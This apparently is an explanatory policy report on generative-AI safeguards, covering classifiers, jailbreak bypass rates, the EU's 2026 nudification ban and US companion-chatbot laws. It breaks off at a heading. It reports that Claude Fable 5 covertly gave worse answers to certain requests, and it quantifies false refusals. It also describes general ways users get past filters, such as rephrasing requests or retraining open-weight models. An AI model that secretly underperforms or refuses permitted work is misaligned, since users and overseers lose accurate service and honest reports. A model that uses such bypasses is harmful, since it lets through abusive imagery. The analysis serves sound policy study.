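# Will safeguards become compulsory for generative AI, and what would they have to cover?

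## What safeguards are, and why some expect them to become compulsory

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. A system that drafts business letters can also draft a fraudulent one, and an image generator can turn a photograph of a classmate into a sexual picture. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or correct such harmful output or misuse. For years the companies that develop these systems chose their own safeguards, but lawmakers have begun to require some. Two Californian laws on chatbots took effect in January 2026, and in December 2026 the European Union began to apply a ban on AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against sexual imagery. Courts, insurers and business customers can also press developers to adopt safeguards without new legislation.

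Up to three companies may be involved in producing a single answer. The provider develops the model and puts it on the market. The deployer uses someone else's model, often inside its own product. The host, usually a cloud company, runs the model on its computers. Each can add safeguards or leave them to the others.

### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose a software company sells an assistant for laboratories, built on GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. A user asks the assistant why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The user might be a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a weapon. The industry calls help that could serve either purpose "dual-use".

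Some safeguards are applied before anyone uses the model. Providers filter the data a model learns from. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the previous generation of models, describes classifiers that reduce harmful training material, including sexual content involving minors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review that over 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. This is a problem for the virus question, because a model without virology would be no use to the vaccine researcher either.

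Refusal training, the next safeguard, teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests the model scored 0.970 out of 1 for safe answers to dual-use biology prompts, and 0.978 for not refusing harmless ones. Users try to get round this training with jailbreaks, which are inputs that draw out what the safeguards should block. The bypass rate is the share of test attempts that succeed.

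Classifiers are separate models that check the main model's inputs or outputs and block any they flag as forbidden. OpenAI runs them in two tiers. A fast classifier sorts conversations by topic and passes anything that touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a slower model, which compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For riskier uses, additional classifiers monitor the model's internal signals while it generates the answer. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and runs a second check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of help that this system restricts, although life-science organisations that pass its vetting can apply for wider access.

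Safeguards can also depend on a user's behaviour and age. An account that keeps probing the safeguards may face closer review, tighter blocking, suspension or a ban. Deployers can attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole laboratory product. When OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, it applies stricter limits on content such as sexual material and self-harm. Laws and companies use the term age assurance for any method of estimating or verifying a user's age.

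The last layer is monitoring and repair after release. Providers look for patterns across many conversations, pay outsiders to attack their systems, and fix the weaknesses they find. The work does not end with one round of fixes. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examined GPT-5.6, it found jailbreaks in every round of testing, and OpenAI reports that the institute expected more even after the reported ones were fixed. Lawmakers who require safeguards have to decide whether the duty covers this continuing work or only the product as first sold.

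The provider controls most of these layers, but not all. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advises companies that build on them to make users sign up, keep an identifier for each call, throttle or suspend repeat offenders, run a moderation check on every prompt, and have people review what the check flags. The deployer controls these measures, which Anthropic presents as suggestions. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that act while a model is running, reports that OpenAI also supplies a framework for guardrails but leaves the application's developer to write the rules. It also reports that Google's cloud platform, which hosts Claude models, screens images that its customers send to them for suspected child sexual abuse material. A legal duty placed only on the provider would therefore miss some safeguards, though extending it to every company involved would invite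 each to shift responsibility to another.

Much of the protection can also be separated from the model quite easily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model in two forms, with extra safeguards on the version for general use. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, users can remove safeguards themselves. The outer filters and account checks stay on the provider's servers, and users can retrain the model to weaken its refusals.

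Safeguards also block some permitted requests from people with innocent purposes, which is called false refusal. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whether a filter or the model itself was responsible. In its test on 100 harmless prompts, a model with no added defences refused 8. Adding an instruction that primed the model to refuse raised the number to 39, but the instruction stopped no harmful requests.

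### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Most of these layers developed under voluntary pledges. In July 2023 the White House secured commitments from seven US companies to make products safe before release, according to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree…* (2023). The companies agreed, among other things, to let outside experts test their systems. In May 2024 a wider international group signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to Freshfields' summary, each signatory promised to set and publish its own threshold for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold.

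*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored signatories on what they had publicly shown, and scores ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. A company with a low score may have acted on its commitments without saying so publicly, but nobody had set up a way to check. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the leading laboratories with investing more in safety than any law required, but objects that they define the risks, choose the tests and revise the promises on their own.

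### Why the promises might harden into duties

One reason to expect safeguards to become compulsory is that the company selling an unsafe product often isn't the one harmed by it. A company can earn revenue from an image generator with weak filters while the harm falls on people shown in fake nude pictures, who may never have used the product. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an ordinary market failure that competition makes worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

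It would be wrong to conclude that developers spend nothing. OpenAI put more than 700,000 GPU-hours of computing into automated attacks on GPT-5.6 before and around its release. But the direction of the effort fits the theory fairly well. The safety frameworks that companies have published concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar catastrophes, and Bengio and colleagues note that non-consensual intimate imagery gets less emphasis in them. (The frameworks were designed for severe risks, and a company may deal with imagery under its ordinary usage policy, so this is suggestive at best.)

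Paying customers can also push against restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude Fable 5, would quietly give worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing rival frontier models. The researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was just as critical, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic soon retreated from the covert limits. The complaint was largely about secrecy and competition, so it is weak evidence about filters for sexual images. Still, users quickly notice safeguards that restrict them, and the people those safeguards protect are often not customers.

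Another argument is that regulators often step in after the first high-profile failure. DAC Beachcroft's *Prediction*, a law firm's note on AI in the insurance industry, presents this as a lesson of history but gives no figures. If this is right, new rules are likely to be narrow as well as sudden, since lawmakers tend to deal with the failure in front of them. A European ban that singles out sexual imagery looks like such a rule.

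Common practice can also become a legal standard. Negligence law requires a company to take reasonable care, and a court can consider what others in the trade do when deciding whether it did. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal study of crimes involving AI agents, argues that attack testing, risk analysis and outside audits are already becoming a baseline for other developers. It also cites a formula, which some scholars use and others dispute, that treats conduct as negligent when P × L > B. P is usually read as the probability of harm, L as the size of the loss and B as the burden of the precaution that would have prevented it. As classifiers get cheaper, B falls, and leaving them out becomes harder to defend even if the danger has not grown.

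Following industry custom does not guarantee legal protection either. *Operational Agency* (2026) draws on an American case in which the court expected tugboat owners to carry radios for weather warnings whether or not other owners did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives a regulatory parallel from Australia, where the authorities acted against the bank Westpac and the casino group Crown, and the lack of adequate automated monitoring was itself the breach. None of these cases involved generative AI, so they show only how a court or regulator could reason about it, not how one will.

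The remaining premise is that buyers and insurers want evidence before they take on a risk. Deloitte, a consultancy that sells audits, forecast in 2024 that insurers would probably demand "stringent risk management practices and guardrails", as they had done with cyber insurance. Anthropic already requires vendors that handle its data to undergo independent security audits and hold recognised certificates, according to its transparency page. Those requirements concern data protection, so a buyer who wants assurance about harmful output needs a different kind of test.

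### Who predicts it, and who doubts it

People have predicted that safeguards would become compulsory since companies made the first voluntary pledges. Bruce Reed, then White House deputy chief of staff, called the 2023 commitments "a bridge to where we need to go" in an interview carried in KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. After the Seoul summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the press that the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", as Tech Monitor reported. StateTech, a magazine for government technology staff, made the bluntest prediction in the headline of *AI Guardrails Will Stop Being Optional in 2026* (2026). The article relies on California's two chatbot laws. Those laws were in force when it appeared, so the headline was correct for the products they cover, but two state laws are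 far too little evidence for a forecast about generative AI in general.

Few people argue that safeguards will never become compulsory. Published doubts are about whether compulsion would be wise or achieve much. The international report that Bengio chairs describes an "evidence dilemma": rules made too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed. It does not take a position on what governments should do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading developers, finds few substantive standards in existing rules, which generally require companies to have some kind of safety policy and in some places let them decide the details. A December 2025 executive order added political uncertainty by directing US federal agencies to review state AI laws, though StateTech points out that such an order cannot override them.

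The evidence so far supports the doubt about substance more than the other doubt. Whether that doubt is justified depends on which pressure is being considered and exactly what becomes compulsory.

### Four routes and three kinds of duty

A statute can bind a company before anyone is harmed, and a regulator can fine the company just for lacking the required safeguard. Under liability law, a court awards compensation after the harm, and other providers adjust to the judgment. Insurers respond to the risk of such judgments by charging premiums, setting conditions or refusing to cover AI risks. A purchaser can write safeguards into the contract and buy elsewhere if the provider will not agree. The maker of a cheap app for undressing people in photographs may want neither insurance nor corporate clients, so only a statute or a lawsuit is likely to reach it. These routes can also be combined.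 *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions proposals to shield developers from some liability if they submit to audits.

"Compulsory" can mean three different things, and California's laws illustrate all of them. SB 243, on companion chatbots, mostly requires specific features. According to StateTech, the operator must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind minors to take breaks, and have a protocol for conversations about suicide. AB 489 requires a result. A chatbot must not suggest that it has licensed medical expertise when it has none, and the company can choose how to prevent this. SB 53 mainly requires frontier developers, the makers of the most capable and costly general-purpose models as each law defines them, to document their own plans by publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents.

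The virus question shows how much these duties differ. Under a duty to have a feature, the laboratory assistant would need a biology classifier, but a poor one might pass. A duty to reach a result would forbid the dangerous answer, so a single successful jailbreak could put the company in breach unless the law allowed for reasonable effort. Under a duty to document, OpenAI would have to publish how it handles such requests and then follow what it published, even if an outsider thought the plan too weak.

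Companies can meet this last kind of duty while keeping their older promises separate. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it introduced in 2023 and rewrote in February 2026, remains voluntary.

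## Europe's ban on AI systems without adequate safeguards against sexual imagery

Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer an AI system in the EU that produces realistic intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The law makes an allowance for reasonable effort, but a company that never meant its system to produce such material can still break the law if it left out "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

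### From the Grok images to a ban

In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing tool to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Users soon filled X with sexualised images of women and girls who had not consented to them. European authorities began investigating X almost at once under two existing laws, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). In a joint statement in February, 61 privacy authorities from around the world expressed concern about image generators built into popular social media, Biometric Update reported.

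The existing laws dealt better with X than with the AI tools. Seck and Maier, who work at the digital-rights group CDT Europe, explain that under the Digital Services Act a platform must remove illegal content once it knows about it. The largest platforms must also assess the risks of a new feature before launching it, and Seck and Maier think X more than likely made no good-faith assessment. But the Act does not cover a stand-alone app that undresses people in photographs. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024, required labels on deepfakes, which do not stop anyone from making them. A code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models mentioned intimate imagery as a risk but let each provider decide whether to address it.

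Legislators were already revising the AI Act when the scandal broke. They had planned the revision, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to ease the burden on business, and it postpones the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each proposed adding a ban on the new image tools. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release. (That vote was on the whole package, so the abstentions say little about support for the ban.)

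The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. The ban itself had a later start date. Less than a year passed between the first Grok images and a binding prohibition, and legislators could hardly have moved so fast without a bill already before them.

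### What the ban covers

The regulation adds two entries to the list of forbidden practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in an earlier EU directive, regardless of consent.

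Much of the detail is in recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty or override an article. Under recital 12, realism depends on how credibly the material depicts the person's face, voice or body, so an absurd setting does not make a fake nude lawful. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or people who do not exist. Brightening an existing intimate photograph is also permitted, because it exposes nothing more.

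The ban does not cover partial nudity if the intimate parts stay hidden. This is a large gap because many of the Grok images on X that prompted the law showed women in bikinis. Seck and Maier warned in March that the drafts would not necessarily cover such images. The final recital confirms this gap, so an image editor that puts any woman into underwear on request can be lawful under the ban. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reports a related problem raised by Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence. Some Muslim women may experience a fake picture of themselves without a hijab as a serious violation, though it shows nothing that the law calls intimate. A rule about anatomy is easier to build into a classifier than one about humiliation, but it misses part of the harm.

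The ban on using such systems is narrower than the ban on supplying them, because it applies only to deployers who set out to make the forbidden material, including those who bypass a lawful system's safeguards. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so a pupil who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph is probably subject to criminal law instead. An EU directive that takes effect in 2027 requires every member state to criminalise producing such material and then making it accessible to the public.

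### The test for providers

Providers can break the ban in two ways. The simpler is to offer a system intended to make the forbidden material, which is illegal whatever filters it has. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so an app advertised as able to undress anyone breaks the ban. A company may still offer a tool for making intimate images of people who agree to them, but Recital 12 calls for a reliable means of collecting and demonstrating their consent.

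General image generators come under a different rule because they aren't sold for making sexual imagery. A provider breaches that rule only if two conditions are both met.

The first concerns whether the system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing features make the forbidden output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". A result that nobody can repeat is not enough, nor is one that users can obtain only by substantially modifying the model.

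The second condition is that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards must "reliably prevent" the forbidden output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that the provider observes or others report. On the natural reading, a provider needs both, so a company with excellent filters could still be in breach if it ignored reports that people were getting past them.

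Recital 12 lists safeguards that a provider could use, and they run through nearly all the layers of protection that developers already apply:

- cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse
- designing prompts safely and controlling outputs
- guardrails on prompts while the system is running
- classifiers and filters for content
- restrictions on use, and detection of abuse
- a notice-and-action channel, through which people report material and the provider responds

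The list is a menu. A provider does not have to adopt every item, and adopting them all would not guarantee compliance.

Whether the ban covers a system depends on the meaning of "reasonable and adequate". Safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system. To be adequate, they must align with the state of the art, meaning roughly the best measures generally available at the time. They must also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce in each specific case the likelihood" of forbidden output. Because "and" joins these two requirements, a company cannot defend itself just by showing that its filters match its competitors'.

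Article 5 requires a safeguard to reliably prevent the output, whereas recital 12 accepts one that makes the output sufficiently unlikely. A strict court could decide that a filter that regularly fails is not reliable, however many images it stops, and the recital could not overrule the article. The softer reading is more likely to prevail, because the article also includes the words "reasonable and adequate", which would mean little if every failure counted as a breach. Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares in June that the measure was "not a strict prohibition".

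### A photo editor whose filters sometimes fail

A hypothetical company sells a photo editor that runs on another developer's image model. Users upload a picture and type the change they want. The company has added a filter for prompts and a classifier that checks finished pictures. A newspaper finds that direct requests for nudity always fail, but a series of innocent-sounding requests about wet or transparent fabric produces a realistic picture with bare breasts about once in 50 attempts.

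The company's purpose looks lawful because its advertising is about holiday photos and product photographs, and its manual forbids sexual content. It would no longer look lawful if the newspaper found that the company had bought search ads aimed at people looking for an "undress" app. A harder case is a provider whose documents describe only lawful uses but which knows that most of its income comes from people making fake nudes. The definition of intended purpose depends on what the provider states, so a regulator might have to treat that company as the seller of a general editor and rely on the test for safeguards.

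Foreseeability would be easy to establish, because after Grok no seller of an editor that can repaint clothing could plausibly claim surprise. The company might argue that a result which appears once in 50 attempts is not "reproducible". The regulation does not define that word or set a minimum rate. But the argument looks weak, because a user can keep trying, and 50 attempts may take only a few minutes. It would be much stronger if the newspaper had obtained one such picture in thousands of attempts and could never do it again.

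Rewording a request is not a technical modification. But if the company also offered a downloadable version, a stranger could publish an add-on that switched off the classifier in two clicks. The add-on would have a large effect on the system and take very little effort to use. It is unclear whether "significant" refers to the effect or the effort, and the answer matters a great deal for downloadable models.

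The company could not defend itself by blaming the developer of the underlying model, because the ban applies to whoever puts the finished system on the market. It would have to show that its own safeguards were adequate, and its test records would be the most useful evidence. If the same series of requests worked 40 times in 50 with the filters off and once in 50 with them on, the company could show that its filters had cut the likelihood of success by a factor of 40. A regulator would probably compare this result with those of similar editors, and ask whether the company had tested indirect requests before launch or only obvious ones.

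Nobody could tell the company in advance whether once in 50 is good enough, because Recital 12 does not specify a threshold, a test method or a number of attempts. The phrase "in each specific case" is also ambiguous. It may refer to each type of system or to each picture that someone tries to make, and the second reading would move the standard back towards perfection.

The company could lower the rate further by refusing to alter clothing in any photograph of a real person. That would also stop people from virtually trying on a jacket, which recital 12 leaves lawful. Nothing in the ban limits false refusals, so a cautious provider will probably block too much and risk losing customers rather than block too little and risk a fine.

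The company would also have difficulty showing that its editor does not produce sexual images of children, because the testing itself could break the law. Recital 13 allows for compliance testing, but only where national law gives testers a defence. A provider's ability to demonstrate this part of its safeguards may therefore vary between member states.

The company's response to the failure alone could decide the case. If a user had reported the fabric requests in October and nobody had read the message, the company would probably be in breach even if its filters were adequate at launch. If it had fixed the weakness within days and looked for variants, it would have a respectable defence. There is no deadline for such a repair. The United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, *Targeted and Ignored*,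 2026), but those rules do not cover repairing the tool that made them.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans the day the bans took effect, so providers became liable to fines before they had a settled explanation of the standard. The Commission is taking comments on the draft until 8 January 2027. The final guidelines may make the standard clearer, but they are unlikely to settle every doubt. The Commission describes its earlier guidelines on forbidden AI practices as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with authority.

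### What critics of the drafts wanted

CDT Europe and AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, both supported a ban but criticised the drafts. Seck and Maier wrote in March 2026, and *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) set out AlgorithmWatch's position in April. The final text addresses only some of their objections.

CDT Europe's main complaint was that the drafts gave too little detail about which safeguards would be enough. Seck and Maier accepted that no technical measure can prevent every forbidden image, and they welcomed the decision to ban only systems without effective safeguards. But each provider could interpret "effective" to suit itself, so Seck and Maier wanted lawmakers to require a detailed explanation of how the safeguards work and how well, in a form that independent technologists could check.

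The final text only partly answers the objection about sufficiency. Recital 12 lists measures and defines "adequate", and the word "demonstrably" means that a provider needs evidence. However, the new provisions of Article 5 do not require the provider to publish that evidence or give outsiders access to the system. A regulator may get to see the photo editor's test records, but the ban gives no such right to the women whose photographs people upload to the editor.

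AlgorithmWatch worried about providers whose safeguards fail despite their best efforts. Users share methods for getting round safeguards in online forums, and Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann considered it "virtually impossible" to guarantee that none will work. They argued that a system should stay legal if users can bypass its safeguards only with considerable effort. The final text largely adopts this position, through the allowance for reasonable safeguards and the condition about significant technical modification. But safeguards must still withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them that need no such modification, so providers are responsible for ordinary jailbreaks, in which the user only rephrases a request.

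AlgorithmWatch was also concerned about open-source development. If someone takes a published model, removes its protections and builds an undressing app, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted that person to be liable, not the original developer. The final text mostly achieves this. Whoever markets the new app is its provider, and someone who bypasses safeguards to make forbidden images can be liable as a deployer. Under recital 12, the corrections expected of a provider also depend on how it released the system, for example as open source. This is sensible because a company can quickly fix its own website but cannot recall files that thousands of people have copied.

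The text does not exempt open-source systems, however, and a developer who releases one with weak protection could still be in breach. Shultz and colleagues think the rules should go further and cover the misuse of open-weight models. Their proposal would move the rules in the opposite direction from AlgorithmWatch's. The regulation leaves room for dispute between the two sides because much depends on when a modification becomes significant.

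The groups also disagreed somewhat about consent. AlgorithmWatch wanted any app that edits pictures of real people to obtain their consent, with exceptions for art and satire. Seck and Maier were warier, because checking consent can mean checking identity, which creates privacy risks, particularly for sex workers. The final text requires a consent mechanism only for systems intended for intimate material, so ordinary photo editors do not need one. The mechanism must comply with the GDPR.

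Providers still have no settled way to know whether the person who clicks "I agree" is the person in the picture. Semenzin argued in June that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, rather than victims having to prove its absence. Requiring sellers of intimate-image tools to be able to demonstrate consent helps with this, at least where the seller is trying to obey the law.

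### The free-speech objection

The EU's legislators acknowledge in recital 14 that the prohibitions interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but they consider this justified because the scope is narrow. The ban on intimate images applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people and allows for consent, and providers of general systems need only reasonable and adequate safeguards. The exception for art is limited. A grotesque nude cartoon of a prime minister is lawful, but a realistic nude image is not, even if it is meant as satire.

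xAI has challenged Minnesota's nudification law, HF 1606, on free-speech grounds. Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and a court can strike it down if it is not. Some features that the European legislators cite would also help a law survive in an American court, especially the limit to real people who have not consented. The allowance for reasonable effort would help too, because a provider that was liable for every forbidden image would have a strong reason to block lawful ones as well, and judges tend to count that against a speech law.

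### Who can enforce it

The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities share enforcement. The AI Office supervises a system when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It would therefore supervise Grok on X. National authorities handle most other systems, including the typical undressing app that a small operator builds on someone else's model.

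This division matters because the national authorities were far from ready. Soares reported in June that only eight of the EU's 27 member states had designated a market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products comply with the law. Even those eight had limited powers until their parliaments passed national legislation. Berdaï said her authority in Luxembourg could act under the GDPR but not yet under the AI Act. Lithuania's communications regulator told Soares it was too early to know which procedures would apply in December.

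Berdaï named Italy and Denmark among the few countries whose laws allowed them to enforce the ban. Denmark's position is not entirely clear, because in early August the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that the country had still not designated its national supervisor. The article was about the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes, so the two accounts may concern different parts of the Act. More countries may have caught up before December, but the June count was low for a law less than six months from taking effect.

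As one would expect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the law, but these sites are the easiest cases under the legal test because their purpose is plain, and they remain online because nobody has yet made them stop.

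The fines may not deter such operators much either. The AI Act limits fines for large companies to the higher of €35 million and 7% of turnover, but for small and medium-sized ones to the lower. An app with a turnover of €1 million a year would risk at most €70,000. An order to leave the market would hurt its operator more, if an authority could find the operator and enforce the order.

Mainstream providers, by contrast, have large revenues and staff in Europe. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, told Soares that most providers already had protections and would face minimal costs. Soares noted in the same article that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women. The ban probably makes an existing practice compulsory for most large companies, and it puts pressure on the few that had resisted adopting it.

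The Commission is also targeting the services through which people find undressing apps. On the first day of the ban, it used the Digital Services Act to formally ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep these apps off their services. The Commission adds that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. Going to court may give victims a way to act in countries where the regulator is not ready.

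Shultz and colleagues would extend the duties much further along this chain, to payment companies, web hosts and the registrars that sell domain names. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. That total includes search results whose content may be gone or may never have existed. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members. Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to an undressing tool. A ban on AI systems may not cover these sites, because they do not generate images.

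## Laws that list the features a chatbot must have

The European ban leaves providers to choose their own safeguards. American state legislatures have been more specific about chatbots, even setting how many hours a day a child may talk to one. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve states had passed laws by September 2026 on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or another ongoing relationship. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine were due to start in 2027. California and New York then each added a much stricter law before the end of October.

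### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. These operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. They must also maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and publish its details. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline.

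Some of SB 243's duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must tell these users in every case that the chatbot is an AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. But the law does not require operators to find out anyone's age, so these duties may never apply to a company that doesn't ask.

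Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. The name apparently refers to Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the new law addresses the weakness over age by requiring an operator either to determine each user's age or to give every user the protections meant for children.

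Operators will determine age mainly through another Californian law, under which apps request a user's age bracket from the device's operating system or an app store. An operator could avoid asking by treating everyone as a child, but adults would then face children's time limits, and the operator could lift those limits only for people it actually knew to be adults, so most large services will probably prefer to determine age.

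An operator that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified one. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe how it tested for these harms, and if it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it found.

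The law also sets defaults for children. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and its push notifications must be off, and use is limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and parents can block access for a child under 16. The operator must have a crisis protocol and take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

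An independent auditor must later report on whether the operator has followed policies that comply with the law. The public will see only a high-level summary. The attorney general will receive a more detailed summary and can request the full report for cause.

The duties start at different times:

| Date | What starts in California |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Determining age, or protecting everyone as a child |
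| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, crisis protocols, default settings and limits on advertising and data use; annual reports on crisis referrals under SB 243 |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for operators to test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, and for the attorney general to open a complaints system |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audit of chatbots already on the market, with another every two years |
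| 1 January 2032 | End of the audit exemption for operators with annual revenue below $500 million |

SB 1119 gives no start date for the age duty or for the clause that deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, so both take effect on California's usual date for new laws, in January 2027. The new time limits do not start until July 2027. Unless another law from the same session fills the gap, California therefore appears to have left a period between those dates with neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits. The age duty will also have little effect in those months, because the protections that depend on it will not yet be in force.

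Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm because an operator lacked the required protections can also sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf.

### New York's twelve prohibited features

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is mainly a list of things a chatbot must not do with a minor. The law firm Fox Rothschild described New York as the first state to prohibit companion features for minors outright. According to the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the ban covers design features that, at any point in a conversation:

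1. suggest that the chatbot is a real or fictional human, is alive or has human emotions
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
3. present outputs as its personal opinions or as emotional appeals
4. flatter the user or behave sycophantically
5. raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response
6. use health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session
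7. deceive minors about its mechanical and non-sentient nature
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, unlawful drug or alcohol use, or substance abuse
10. encourage secrecy, isolation or not seeking help from professionals or suitable adults
11. put user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
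12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

An operator may offer these features only to users whom it has checked and found not to be minors. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this as giving everyone the child's version until they are proven to be adults. The operator can take a user's word that they are a minor, but it must check a claim to be an adult. It must offer more than one method of age assurance, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information used for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires the operator to keep it.

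Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it. The bill originally let injured users sue for punitive damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), but the signed version does not.

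California generally requires "reasonable measures" against bad behaviour by chatbots. New York's list has no such allowance, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says it is unclear whether one unexpected output could make an operator liable, Brinsa reports. A company could reply that one sentence is not a "design feature". That argument seems reasonable for a single compliment, but much weaker if the chatbot flatters children every day.

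The text also leaves open what counts as one violation. If a chatbot flattered 1,000 children and a court counted each child once, the maximum penalty would be $25 million. If the court counted each message, the maximum could be many times that.

The bill's effective date is 1 January 2027, and an Associated Press report, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), gives the same date. Bot Mutiny warned that a memo accompanying the governor's approval might change the date, and found one news report that gave 1 June instead. Companies would be unwise to plan on the later date.

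### Colorado's law and the reach to general assistants

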